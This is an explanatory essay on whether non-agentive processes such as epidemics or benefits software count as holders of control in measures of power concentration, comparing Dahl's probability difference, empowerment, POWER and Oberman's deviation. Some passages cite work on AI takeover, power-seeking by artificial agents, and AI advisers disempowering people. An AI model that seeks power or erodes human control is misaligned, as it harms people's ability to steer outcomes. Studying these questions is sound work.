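# Whether processes without agency count as holders of control when power concentration is measured

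## What a measure of power concentration does and why it needs a list of holders

Power concentration is the extent to which a few people or organisations hold the power over what happens in a committee, a country or the world. Interest in measuring it has grown lately because some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to put more power into fewer hands than any government or company has so far. A measure of power concentration turns a description of who decides what into a number, which can be used to compare two voting rules, or the same country at two dates.

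A measure of power concentration depends on a list of the parties that share the power, and anything on that list counts as a holder of control. For a committee, the list is the membership roll. The list is harder to make for a country, because a good part of what happens there isn't anyone's decision.

Suppose an epidemic lasts two years in a country and does more than any minister to settle which shops close, who finishes school and how the next election goes. Suppose also that the welfare office uses software that grants and refuses claims without an official looking at them. If the epidemic or the software settles more than any person does, whether power has become more concentrated depends on what is listed as a holder. Someone who lists the epidemic finds a very large new holder and concludes that power is more concentrated. Someone who lists only people finds that the decisions of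 the president, ministers and employers count for less than before, but the balance among them may not have changed.

Nobody doubts that the epidemic has influence, meaning that it causally affects outcomes. The disagreement is about whether it has control, meaning the ability to steer which outcome occurs, and whether steering requires an agent, something that has goals and chooses actions based on them.

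### Power to do something and power over someone

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces much of theorists' disagreement about the word "power" to two meanings. Power-to is a capacity to do or get something. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes described a person's power as the present means to some future good, and the political theorist Hanna Pitkin pointed out that the word is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able". A farmer who buys a tractor gains power-to and need not take any from the neighbours. Power-over is getting other people to do what one wants. Some theorists treat it as a kind of power-to, the capacity to impose one's will, but Pitkin thought the two concepts too different to merge.

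An epidemic has no goals, so power-to fits it badly. Whether power-over fits is less clear. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl famously equated A's power over B with how far A can make B act differently from the way B would have acted anyway. The idea still works if A is a virus, since the virus got people to stay indoors who would otherwise have gone out. Dahl noted that ordinary speech extends power to inanimate objects, but he confined his own definition to human beings, with actors that include roles, offices, governments and nation-states as well as individuals and groups. That scope was sensible for ranking United States senators, but it doesn't show that a virus lacks power. His measure of power doesn't exclude a virus either. He measured the amount of A's power by how much A's action changes the probability of B's response, and remarked that this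 quantity does not depend on what A intends.

Many later writers start from an older definition by the sociologist Max Weber. *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (Weber 1922) defines power as the probability that "one actor within a social relationship" can carry out his will despite resistance, whatever that probability rests on. Weber added that all conceivable combinations of circumstances may put a person in a position to impose his will, so circumstances enter his theory as the basis of somebody's power. He did not discuss epidemics in this connection, but under his definition an outbreak that lets a prime minister rule by decree would be part of the basis of the prime minister's power, and the prime minister would remain the holder. Weber also wrote that drought or floods in imperial China could force a monarch to do public penance or even to abdicate. He treated such disasters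 as signs that the monarch lacked the virtue of a legitimate ruler, not as rival holders of power.

Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026) borrows from Weber and defines power as "the ability of an actor to secure outcomes it favours", including when others resist. Because the definition doesn't require resistance, it covers power-to as well as power-over. Both this definition and Weber's depend on the word "actor" but barely explain it. Who Rules America?'s *Studying Power* quotes another formulation, in which Weber wrote of "a man or a number of men", and that would exclude an AI system. Stead and Hobbs's "it" leaves room for a company, a state and perhaps a machine. An epidemic doesn't meet their definition, because it is hardly an actor and favours no outcome.

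Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration requires three things. First, AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire economic, political or military power, or power over what people know and believe. Second, the actor or group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people, that is, to take away their ability to secure what they want. Third, the disempowerment becomes entrenched in a self-reinforcing order that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. They give hardware as an example of a possible starting point, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's computing capacity for AI. In their account, entrenchment depends on whether rulers still need other people's cooperation. Heads of state have always needed generals, officials and soldiers, who could refuse, but loyal AI systems might make these people unnecessary.

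The first component requires an actor, so the definition would not cover a case in which most people lost their say and no one gained it, however bad the result. Other writers call this possibility gradual disempowerment.

### Four steps from outcomes to a number

Building a measure of power concentration involves four steps:

1. Choose the outcomes over which control matters.
2. Assign control shares, the fractions of control over those outcomes that belong to each holder.
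3. Decide who or what may hold a share.
4. Compute a concentration index, a single number for how unevenly the shares fall.

The order can vary, and in practice the list of holders often comes first. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) uses the United Nations Security Council as a test case. The outcome is whether a proposal passes. The holders are the fifteen members, five permanent and ten not, and a proposal passes if all five permanent members and at least four of the others vote for it. Abe compares three established ways of assigning the shares of power. A permanent member has about 100 times as much power as a non-permanent member under the Shapley-Shubik index, about 10 times as much under the Banzhaf index and about 2.5 times as much under the Deegan-Packel index.

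The Deegan-Packel index counts only minimal winning coalitions, those that would lose if any member dropped out, and divides each equally among its members. On the Security Council, every such coalition has nine members. A permanent member belongs to all of them and gets one ninth of the control, while a non-permanent member belongs to two in five and gets two forty-fifths. Abe derives a concentration index proportional to the sum of the squares of these shares. The sum is about 0.08, compared with 0.07 if all fifteen members had equal shares. Abe's derivation does not cover the Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices, but summing the squares of the shares implied by their rounded ratios gives about 0.14 and 0.19 respectively. The council therefore looks nearly equal or markedly unequal depending on how one assigns control. Abe observes that critics of a voting rule have an incentive to pick the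 index that makes concentration look large, and its supporters have an incentive to pick one that makes it look small.

All of this assumes a fixed list of holders. Two properties of Abe's index show how changing the list could affect the measurement. Adding a player who belongs to no minimal winning coalition does not change the index, so listing something that has no control does no harm. But replacing every player with two identical copies halves the index, so how the holders are listed can change the number even when the pattern of decisions stays the same.

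An epidemic on the list of holders would be a player with some control. Suppose it determines half of the outcomes in a country and fifty officials determine the other half in equal parts (these figures are invented). With the epidemic on the list, the sum of the squared shares is about 0.26. Removing it and scaling up the officials' shares to total one gives 0.02. The index differs by a factor of about thirteen, even though the outcomes and each official's actions are the same. (Scaling up is only one way to treat the unheld share, the fraction of outcomes determined by something not on the list.) A better formula cannot settle which number is right, because that depends on who belongs on the list.

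In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues had to choose which holders to list for their proposed compound measure of the power of those who shape AI. They knew of work on the power of algorithms themselves, in which one author argues that algorithms exercise power when they prioritise, classify, associate and filter. They left algorithms off their list and started from four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. They also doubt that any single figure can describe an actor's total power, since power is a relation between two parties and its dimensions may not share a common scale. They would rather map who has what kind of power over whom.

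Iris Marion Young went further and rejected the idea of shares. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she saw power as a relation, not a kind of stuff that individuals possess in larger or smaller amounts, and thought that in a country like the United States it can be widely dispersed while domination remains tight. If she is right, a low index is compatible with a great deal of domination, which is a good reason to interpret it carefully. The list is still needed, because an account of power relations has to name the parties to each one.

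### Few people steering, or nobody

The list matters particularly to people who study the long-term future, because many of their warnings concern a small group that decides everything. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, starts from a world where no country earns more than a quarter of global output and no company as much as one per cent. It then describes how automation could give a few people the power to make all the important decisions about the future. The profile treats a takeover by AI systems with goals of their own as a separate problem that some of the same dynamics could produce. In an 80,000 Hours interview, its author, Rose Hadshar, describes a version of power concentration that would be easy to miss, in which elections continue and candidates compete over handouts while a handful of oligarchs settle foreign policy and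 investment behind the scenes. A measure that listed voters and gave each an equal share would not show this concentration.

The worry about concentrated power is that it could last a long time, as well as that it is unfair. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, covers cases from a single world dictator to a world in which far fewer actors than today hold most of the power. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure its power for the next twenty, and then use those twenty years to secure the next forty.

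Other writers fear the reverse, a future that nobody steers. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition between actors drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture, which competitive pressure brought about without anyone choosing it. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells stories in which humanity dies out as a result of AI, although no single human or automated agency is the cause. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* lists people enforcing their will on others and humanity losing its ability to steer as separate forms of disempowerment.

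A measure of power concentration has to distinguish an evolutionary future, which competition drives, from one that a dictator rules, because the remedies conflict. *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future, and one of them is a world government. Forethought considers a world government one way power could become entrenched. If competition is listed as a holder, both futures can score as highly concentrated, and a policymaker who reads only the index cannot tell whether the world needs more central authority or less.

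The list of holders can be hard to write even for someone who knows all the facts. 80,000 Hours points out that a government run by AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator has died. Control might then belong to the dead dictator, the systems, or no one. Natural processes pose a different problem. Forethought notes that disease, floods and droughts have often upended the existing order, and expects advanced technology to make almost all such risks manageable. If a measure counts natural processes as holders, bringing them under control removes some large holders and could lower measured concentration just when rulers become harder to dislodge.

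### Three answers

One answer is that only agents hold control, and that an epidemic is part of the circumstances in which they exercise it. The definitions of Weber and of Stead and Hobbs suggest this answer. It ties power to someone whom others can resist, petition or remove. But if one simply rescales the shares of the remaining agents, the index can stay the same even when they decide much less. If the epidemic in the invented country settled nine tenths of the outcomes instead of half, the fifty officials would still divide the remainder equally, and the index would stay at 0.02. This view also requires a test of agency to determine whether the benefits software is a holder.

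The opposite answer is that anything that shapes outcomes holds control over them, whether or not it has goals. This fits ordinary speech, as Dahl acknowledged, and it assigns every outcome to a holder. But it also means that a large enough hurricane increases measured power concentration. Someone who saw the index rise would then look for a person or group that had seized power, when the cause was the weather.

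The remaining answer is that the right list depends on what the measure is for. Dahl expected working definitions of power to differ in important ways because each has to suit a particular research problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the theorist Mark Haugaard for the view that one should judge a concept of power by how well it serves its users' purpose. A court that wants to know whether a president has too much power can leave the epidemic off the list, but a planning office that wants to know how much of the country's fate anyone controls has to include it. This answer seems the most reasonable of the three but also the easiest to abuse, because the incentive that Abe found in the choice among voting indices also applies to the choice of holders. For example, a minister who does not want to answer for refused benefit claims has good reason to want the software listed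 as a holder. The political theorist Steven Lukes argued that ways of thinking about power can help keep power structures in place, partly by hiding how those structures work.

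## How control over an outcome is quantified

The formula for control can determine whether an epidemic counts as a holder, so someone measuring power concentration may never consider the question separately. Some formulas assign as much control to an epidemic as to an official who makes the same difference to what happens. Others assign it none, in which case adding it to the list of holders does not change Abe's concentration index.

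The formulas can be compared using an invented country with two farming districts. In the east, the harvest fails with probability 0.8 if an epidemic at sowing time leaves farmers too sick to work, and with probability 0.3 if there is no epidemic. The west has no epidemic, but an official there decides whether to open the granaries that hold the seed. The western harvest fails with probability 0.8 if the official keeps them closed and 0.3 if the official opens them. Neither Dahl nor those who later proposed these formulas considered such a case, so this example applies the formulas beyond the cases they were written for.

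### Dahl's difference in probabilities

Dahl defined the amount of A's power over B as the difference between two probabilities, M = p₁ − p₂. Here p₁ is the probability that B does something if A acts in a certain way, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does not act. If the Senate votes to raise taxes with probability 0.4 after the president appeals for the increase on television, and with probability 0.1 otherwise, M is 0.3. If a student reads a book over the holidays with probability 0.99 after the professor threatens to fail him, and with probability 0.01 otherwise, M is 0.98. M is zero when B's response is equally likely whether or not A acts.

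In the west, closing the granaries gives M = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, with the failed harvest treated as B's response. In the east, the epidemic also has an M of 0.5 if its presence is treated as an action. Dahl also required that A's action precede B's response and that there be some connection between the two, and an outbreak at sowing time meets both requirements. His definition excludes the epidemic only because he stipulated that power is a relation among people.

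The two figures of 0.5 come from different kinds of comparison, though. For his study of the Senate, Dahl used a variant that compares what happens when a senator works for a bill with what happens when the senator works against it. The difference is the sum of two steps, from opposing the bill to doing nothing and from doing nothing to supporting it. Suppose that when the western official gives no order, villagers open a few granaries themselves and the risk of failure is 0.5. Closing them all then raises the risk by 0.3 and opening them all lowers it by 0.2, so the two steps add up to the official's figure of 0.5. The official can move the risk in either direction, whereas the epidemic's 0.5 is a single step from absence to presence, with no step the other way.

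The sign of the result is also harder to interpret for an epidemic. Dahl allowed negative power, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn and the request leads the boy to go swimming instead. Researchers have to choose which response counts as positive, and Dahl expected them often to consider what the actor intended. An epidemic has no intentions, so whether it has 0.5 of power over failure or −0.5 over success is a matter of convention.

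Dahl would also have wanted a reason for comparing an epidemic with an official. He thought researchers could rank two actors only if the actors, their means, the people they affect and those people's responses were all comparable. He found no general test of comparability and left researchers to judge it based on the purpose of the ranking.

Scores based on records alone can be misleading. Dahl deliberately avoided the question of whether power is a kind of cause, and he and his colleagues had only roll-call votes with which to rank 34 senators. Dahl pointed out that a senator who took no position, always guessed correctly how the majority would vote and voted the same way would rank highest, although the Senate had power over him and he had none over it. He called this the problem of the chameleon. An epidemic's score could be too high for a similar reason. If droughts cause both disease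 and bad harvests, harvests will fail after outbreaks even where healthy neighbours do all the sowing.

### Empowerment and the range of choice

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposes a measure of control drawn from communication theory. It treats an agent's actions as a signal and the agent's later sensor readings as the message received. The more an observer could learn about the actions from them, the more the actions must have shaped the readings.

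To compute empowerment, one lists the actions or sequences of actions open to the agent and calculates the probability of each later state after each one. For any given mix of actions, the mutual information is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information over all possible mixes, known as the channel capacity, and is measured in bits. In a world without chance, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, so an agent that can reach eight states has three bits of empowerment and an agent that can reach only one has none. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that empowerment is also zero when an agent can choose between actions but they have no effect.

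The official in the west has about 0.19 bits of control. This maximum is reached when the official closes the granaries 51 per cent of the time. The harvest then fails 55.5 per cent of the time, so its outcome has 0.99 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the official's decision reduces that to 0.80 bits on average, a difference of 0.19. An official whose decision fully determined whether the harvest failed would have one bit.

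The epidemic gets zero. It has one course only, so the harvest cannot reveal which course it took.

But this result does not follow from the arithmetic alone. An analyst who enters "epidemic" and "no epidemic" as two actions will get 0.19 bits for the epidemic as well. An assumption about who chooses the action rules this out. Klyubin and colleagues write that channel capacity, unlike mutual information, requires complete control over the input, and they imagine an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction to the subject also titled *Empowerment*, likewise assume that whatever chooses the action is free to act. They also want the probabilities to describe what happens when someone intervenes on the action, since correlations could mislead. An epidemic cannot intervene on itself, although a laboratory could intervene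 on it. In the diagrams in these papers, the epidemic would belong to R, the variable for the rest of the system.

A system needs little to count as having an actuator and a sensor. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that applies to all species, and one of their examples is a bacterium, which can move to more places when it has more sugar. A microbe could therefore have some empowerment over its immediate surroundings while the epidemic it belongs to has none over the harvest.

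An epidemic can still affect the measurement by changing how much control other holders have. Salge and colleagues define a version of empowerment that depends on the state of the world. Suppose the epidemic spreads to the west, where the harvest now fails with probability 0.9 if the granaries are closed and 0.8 if they are open. The official's empowerment falls from 0.19 bits to about 0.014, a loss of more than nine tenths, and no other holder gains any.

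Empowerment has drawbacks as a measure of who matters. The original version counts only effects that the agent can sense, so an official who can cause a famine but never hears how the harvest went has no empowerment. Measuring effects on the state of the world instead of the agent's sensors avoids this problem. A harder problem is that bits take no account of stakes. A clerk who can reliably choose among eight colours for the grain sacks has three bits, about sixteen times as many as the official who can cause a famine. The measure makes sense only after someone has decided which outcomes count.

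Converting bits into shares of control is also awkward. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several agents who interact. Suppose two officials must both agree before the granaries open. If one always refuses, the other has zero bits, and if one always agrees, the other has 0.19. Both figures are valid, but computing either requires an assumption about the rest of the world. For a person and a robot, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) averages over the robot's behaviour and treats the robot as part of the environment. This makes the person's empowerment easier to measure, but it means that the same robot can count as a holder of control in one calculation and as part of the environment in another.

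Ranges of choice can be compared without reducing them to a number. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. An agent that has been destroyed has only one lottery left. The epidemic also has only one, because the risk of failure is 0.8 once it strikes. The official can set the risk at 0.3 or 0.8, or anywhere in between by choosing at random between the two, and so has more power than the epidemic. Tarsney shows that this method often can't rank two positions. For example, an official who could set the risk between 0.1 and 0.5 would rank neither above nor below one who could set it between 0.3 and 0.8. A concentration index needs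 a number for each holder, and this method doesn't supply one.

### POWER and the value of what one can get

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it with a quantity called POWER. A goal is a list of rewards, one for each state of the world. POWER is the average, over many goals drawn at random, of the value the agent could obtain from its present state by following the best plan for each goal. In symbols, it is (1 − γ)/γ times the average of V*(s) − R(s), where V*(s) is the value of the best plan from state s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and γ is the weight given to future rewards relative to present ones. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, and the fraction keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

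They preferred this to empowerment partly because empowerment needs an arbitrary horizon. In one small environment they describe, an agent's empowerment depends on whether the horizon is an even or odd number of steps.

POWER gives a surprisingly high score to something with no alternatives. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely. An agent permanently stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The stuck agent's score is therefore only a quarter lower.

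The harvest example gives a similar result. The epidemic has only one possible course, which leads to a mixture of failure and success with an average reward of 0.50. The official can bring about failure with probability 0.8 and success with probability 0.7, and prefers each under half of the goals, so the official's POWER is about 0.58. Most of this score doesn't depend on the official's decisions, since a stone would score 0.50. If every outcome carried a reward between 0.9 and 1, the stone would score 0.95.

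An obvious fix is to subtract what would have happened anyway, which leaves 0.08 for the official and zero for the epidemic. Turner and colleagues suggest a more interesting fix in an appendix, for agents that do not know how to achieve their goals. They observe that the reader could follow a plan that includes buying a winning lottery ticket, but that it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win. They therefore replace the best plan that exists with the best plan the agent knows about. This requires a rule that maps each goal to a plan.

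The paper's example has five possible end states, two of which can be reached only through two particular actions among an astronomical number of useless ones. A learner who knows nothing acts at random whatever the goal, so it gets only the average reward, which is 1/2 on the scale from 0 to 1. The score rises to 3/4 once the learner knows how to reach three of the end states, and to 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. An epidemic gets only the average, like the learner who knows nothing, because its course doesn't depend on any goal. This version of the measure therefore handles a case that the phrase "no alternatives" misses, since a virus can mutate in many directions and the epidemic could go many different ways.

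All of these scores depend on which goals one averages over. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that if the only goal considered is to reach the dead end, the dead end has the greatest possible POWER.

### What a person can guarantee and how far an adviser can move the world

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, asks how much power a person can lose to an AI system that only gives advice. In the model, the person follows the advice some fraction of the time and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. (The fraction can grow as the adviser's messages build reliance.) Oberman sets four conditions on a measure of power for this setting:

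1. It must not depend on a guess about which goals are likely.
2. It must track steering and not luck, that is, the ability to make outcomes different, whatever the value of the outcomes already within reach.
3. It must be zero when the adviser's messages have no effect, and equal to the power of an agent acting directly when the person always complies.
4. It must give a single figure for how much the person has lost.

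Oberman defines power differently for the person and the adviser, because people care about what the person can still secure and how much of a threat the adviser poses. The adviser's capacity to destroy therefore counts as power.

The person's power is what they can guarantee, meaning the best result for each goal that they can secure by their own choices when the adviser sends the worst possible messages. In the western district, a farmer who wants a good harvest can count on a probability of only 0.2, since the official might close the granaries. This holds even if the official has opened them every year. Oberman gives the example of a perfectly kind adviser who always recommends what the person would have done anyway. The guarantee still falls, because the person could not resist if the adviser stopped being kind. The use of the worst case is deliberate and follows the philosopher Philip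 Pettit, for whom people are unfree if someone else could interfere with them at will, whether or not anyone does.

For the farmer in the east, the worst case is also 0.2, but the reason for using the worst case no longer applies, because an epidemic has no will. If outbreaks come one year in five, the farmer could reasonably average over them and expect a good harvest with probability 0.6. The farmer's power is thus 0.2 if one treats the epidemic as an opponent and 0.6 if one treats it as a chance event, like weather, so one has to decide whether the epidemic is an agent before the definition gives a number.

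The adviser's power is a deviation, the furthest that its messages can move the world from its default course. Oberman measures this distance by total variation, the largest difference in any event's probability between two scenarios. With a single harvest and two outcomes, this is the difference in the risk of failure. If the default is a year without disease, the epidemic's deviation is 0.5. Oberman remarks that Dahl's definition expresses the same idea in prose, with the default course as what B would "otherwise do", so the figures agree, as expected.

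This result holds even though the epidemic has no alternatives to choose between. Some advisers have none either. Oberman, making a different point, describes an adviser whose only possible message is "do B". If the person would otherwise do A and follows the advice 30 per cent of the time, this adviser has a deviation of 0.3 in a single decision.

The result depends a good deal on the default. Oberman concedes that the default is a commitment, but the choice is fairly natural for an adviser, since one can in principle observe what a person does before the adviser arrives. It is less natural for epidemics. If the default is an average year, with an outbreak one year in five, the risk of failure is already 0.4 and the epidemic's deviation falls to 0.4. Someone who considers outbreaks normal could bring the deviation close to zero by choosing as the default a district where they occur almost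 every year.

Oberman also admits that total variation ignores how severe an outcome is, so a poor harvest and a famine count the same if their probabilities shift by the same amount. Small deviations can add up over many steps. In Oberman's figures, with an effective horizon of ten steps, a person could lose up to half of everything they stood to gain if 5 per cent of the probability moved at each step. A score based on one harvest may therefore understate the effect of a disease that returns every year.

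The table gives the results for the two districts. The concentration index in the last column is the sum of the squared control shares, assuming that the official and the epidemic are the only holders and that each one's share is proportional to its score.

| Measure | Official | Epidemic | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl's difference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Empowerment | 0.19 bits | 0 | 1.00 |
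| POWER | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Oberman's deviation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The country looks like a dictatorship of one official under empowerment, but control looks evenly split between the official and the epidemic under Dahl's difference or Oberman's deviation. Those two measures compare the world with the epidemic to the world without it, so any process that makes a difference gets a share of control. Empowerment measures what a candidate could bring about by choosing differently, which excludes anything that doesn't choose. POWER also gives a nearly even split, but only because it scores everything on the value of whatever happens to it.

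A researcher could easily pick one of these formulas for convenience, since Dahl's needs only two probabilities and empowerment comes with standard algorithms. The researcher would then be taking a position on whether processes such as epidemics hold control, probably without noticing, and a reader who sees only the index will not notice either.

### Being powerful and being lucky

Oberman's contrast between steering and luck has an older counterpart in political theory. In a 1980 article, Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) quotes his definitions. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying. Decisiveness is how much trying increases that probability. Power depends on how much opposition you can overcome, so you have more of it if you remain decisive across a wider range of unfavourable preferences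 among other people. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful.

Suppose a grain merchant in the east has full barns and hopes for a bad harvest, which would raise prices. In an epidemic year, the merchant gets one with probability 0.8 by doing nothing, so the merchant's luck is 0.8 and decisiveness is 0. The western official, who wants a good harvest, would get one with probability 0.5 by giving no order and 0.7 by opening the granaries, so the official's luck is 0.5 and decisiveness is 0.2. The merchant is more likely to be satisfied, but only the official can be said to have power. How much power depends on who could stop the granaries from opening. An official who can open them against the wishes of the governor and the garrison has more power than one who can open them only when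 nobody objects.

Barry's distinction excludes the epidemic for a different reason than empowerment does. Luck and decisiveness both depend on what an actor wants, and the epidemic has no desires, so it has neither. If it did want the harvest to fail, its decisiveness would be 0.5, and it would also overcome a great deal of opposition, since people catch diseases whatever they would prefer. It would then meet the rest of the definition and count as one of the most powerful actors in the country.

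Theorists disagree about where to draw the line between power and luck. Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea, argues that some groups are systematically lucky, in that they get what they want without acting because of how society works. His main example is capitalists, whose interests elected governments look after because governments depend on a healthy economy. Lukes and Haglund object that a lasting match between a group's interests and what happens, unlike a lottery win, is not plausibly chance. They argue that political choices gave capitalists more power in some countries than in others, and that calling the result luck takes those choices out of politics. They conclude that the distinction between power and luck, like every conception of power, carries a moral and political viewpoint. *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (Dowding, 2003), a reply to criticism from Barry, defends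 the idea as producing fewer anomalies and providing a better basis for empirical research.

Lukes and Haglund's point applies to the merchant if the east has epidemics because merchants have spent years blocking a public hospital. In that case, 0.8 is a poor measure of the merchant's luck, because some of that luck came from earlier power. The numbers don't show how far back to look for such power.

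### Whether the steering condition assumes its answer

One could object that a condition like Oberman's assumes its conclusion. If a measure of power must track steering, and an epidemic does not steer, then an epidemic has no power by definition. That would give someone who thinks epidemics do hold control no reason to change their mind.

The objection is partly right, but Oberman's condition does not settle how to score the epidemic. Oberman explains steering as the ability to make outcomes different and contrasts it with the value of the outcomes within reach. POWER fails this condition because it gives a high score to a state in which rewards arrive regardless of what anyone does. Empowerment and Oberman's deviation both meet it, but empowerment gives the epidemic zero and the deviation, when extended to this case, gives it 0.5. The condition therefore cannot decide between the two scores.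 It excludes those who merely benefit from what happens, such as the merchant, but the epidemic caused the harvest to fail.

The objection succeeds against a stronger reading, on which steering means selecting an outcome in light of a goal, because this excludes the epidemic by definition. Cases like the chameleon and the lottery ticket do not justify that reading. They show that getting what one wants is not enough for power, which is a good reason to exclude the lucky, but they leave open whether making a difference is enough.

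A better argument for the stronger reading is that a score for control should predict what would happen if the holder's aims changed. The official's 0.19 bits do this. If petitioners persuade the official, or voters replace the official with someone who has other aims, the harvest is likely to change. The modified version of POWER also depends on how an agent's plan responds to its goal. The epidemic's 0.5 measures how much a vaccine would help, which a health ministry needs to know, but there is nobody to persuade or replace. This argument doesn't depend on the meaning of "steering", but it will only convince people who want the measure for that kind of prediction. It also leaves open how much responsiveness to goals is enough.

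## What something must be able to do to hold control

Writers on power and agency disagree about how much something must be able to do before it holds control. The weakest condition is that it affects what happens. Stronger conditions require, in rough order of strictness, feedback, goals, alternatives, a will or intentions. The order is only rough because something can meet a later condition without meeting an earlier one. A tossed coin, for example, has alternatives, since it can land either way, but it has no goals.

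### Making a difference and regulating

Something makes a difference to an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. An epidemic, a thermostat, a company and a rock that falls on a road can all do this. The condition excludes bystanders, such as the eastern grain merchant.

Testing whether something made a difference to an outcome can exclude real causes. If an epidemic ruins a district's harvest, but a drought would have ruined it anyway, the epidemic made no difference to whether the harvest failed. Gilabert's *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* addresses a similar problem about people. When A gets B to do something, someone else might have got B to do it if A had not, so Gilabert asks whether the result would have come about in exactly the same way. This test counts the epidemic as a cause, but it also counts almost everything else in the district, since it all affects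 exactly how the harvest fails.

A thermostat doesn't just affect a room's temperature. It measures the temperature and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* explains this kind of behaviour using cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. A process that feeds its output back into its input in a way that suppresses deviations behaves as if it were striving for an end state. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a pit also reaches the same place from many starting points, but it needs no energy to stay there, whereas a room needs a constant supply of energy to stay warm in winter.

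A simple epidemic is more like the ball, because it dies down when too few people are left to infect. Sometimes the number of cases stays near one level for months because people stay at home when it rises and go out again when it falls. That involves feedback, but the people are doing the regulating. Requiring feedback therefore excludes the epidemic, but it counts every thermostat as a holder of control, along with the person who set it.

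### Setting goals and achieving them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that the holder wants, or a set of such states. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever people do. An honest lottery winner did not control the draw, because nobody can win reliably without cheating.

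On this account, control has four requirements. The holder must be able to set goals and replace them. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It needs enough capacity to counteract whatever disturbs its plans, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. The goals of its parts must also fit its main goals. The official in the western district could fail on any of these, for example by learning too late that sowing has begun or by employing guards who sell the seed.

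Chin and colleagues call whatever sets the goals an "entity" and whatever the entity uses to achieve them a "system". One thing can be both. A thermostat is part of the system, since a person chose the temperature. An entity can be any biological, cyber-physical or social actor that can set goals, including companies, loosely organised research communities and AI systems that behave in a sufficiently goal-directed way. Entities don't have to be conscious or state their goals. For example, the field of mathematics never adopted the goal of discovering mathematical truths, but an observer can infer that goal from what the field does.

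If observers may infer goals this freely, someone could argue that a virus has the goal of spreading. The requirement that an entity be able to replace its goals is a reason to resist that argument, because a virus cannot give up spreading for something else the way a mathematician can lose interest in one question and take up another.

### Alternatives, will and intention

A stronger condition is that the holder could have done otherwise. A working thermostat in a cold room can only turn on the heating. *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* distinguishes acting from merely reacting, as a billiard ball does when another ball hits it. It counts organisms as agents to the extent that they interact with one another to choose how to respond to challenges. On this basis it includes bacterial films and slime moulds, so a condition that requires choice can still admit microbes.

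On Gilabert's definition, an agent has power over an outcome to the extent that it can voluntarily determine whether the outcome occurs. The agent's choices need not be conscious. The definition excludes water's power to dissolve sugar. It also excludes a person's power to displace water by accidentally falling into a pond, because the person is not acting as an agent at that moment. It covers power over things as well as people, and it counts collective agents such as trade unions, armies and states as holders of power, but not social structures such as a system of property rights.

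Gilabert calls this "agential power" and accepts that other things have other kinds of power, so he could agree that an epidemic is powerful in some sense. He focuses on agents because he wants a concept of power that helps people decide what agents can and should do. That is a good reason in political theory, where the aim is to criticise and reform how people treat each other.

The two accounts often agree. Suppose the governor threatens to shoot the official unless the granaries stay closed. According to Chin and colleagues, the governor is in control because the governor set the goal and is using the official to achieve it. The governor also has power under Gilabert's definition, which covers coercion. The accounts can disagree about an AI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Chin and colleagues ask whether the agent behaves as if it sets and pursues goals,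 which an observer can investigate. Gilabert's definition depends on whether anything the agent does is voluntary, and it is much less clear how to find that out.

The strictest condition comes from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who defined power in 1938 as the production of intended effects. Suppose the official closes the granaries to save seed for next year, knowing that this will probably make this year's harvest fail. The official voluntarily causes the failure but does not intend it, so on a strict reading of Russell's definition it is not an exercise of power. A company's pollution of a river is not an exercise of power either, for the same reason. A measure built on this definition would leave out much of what powerful people do to others.

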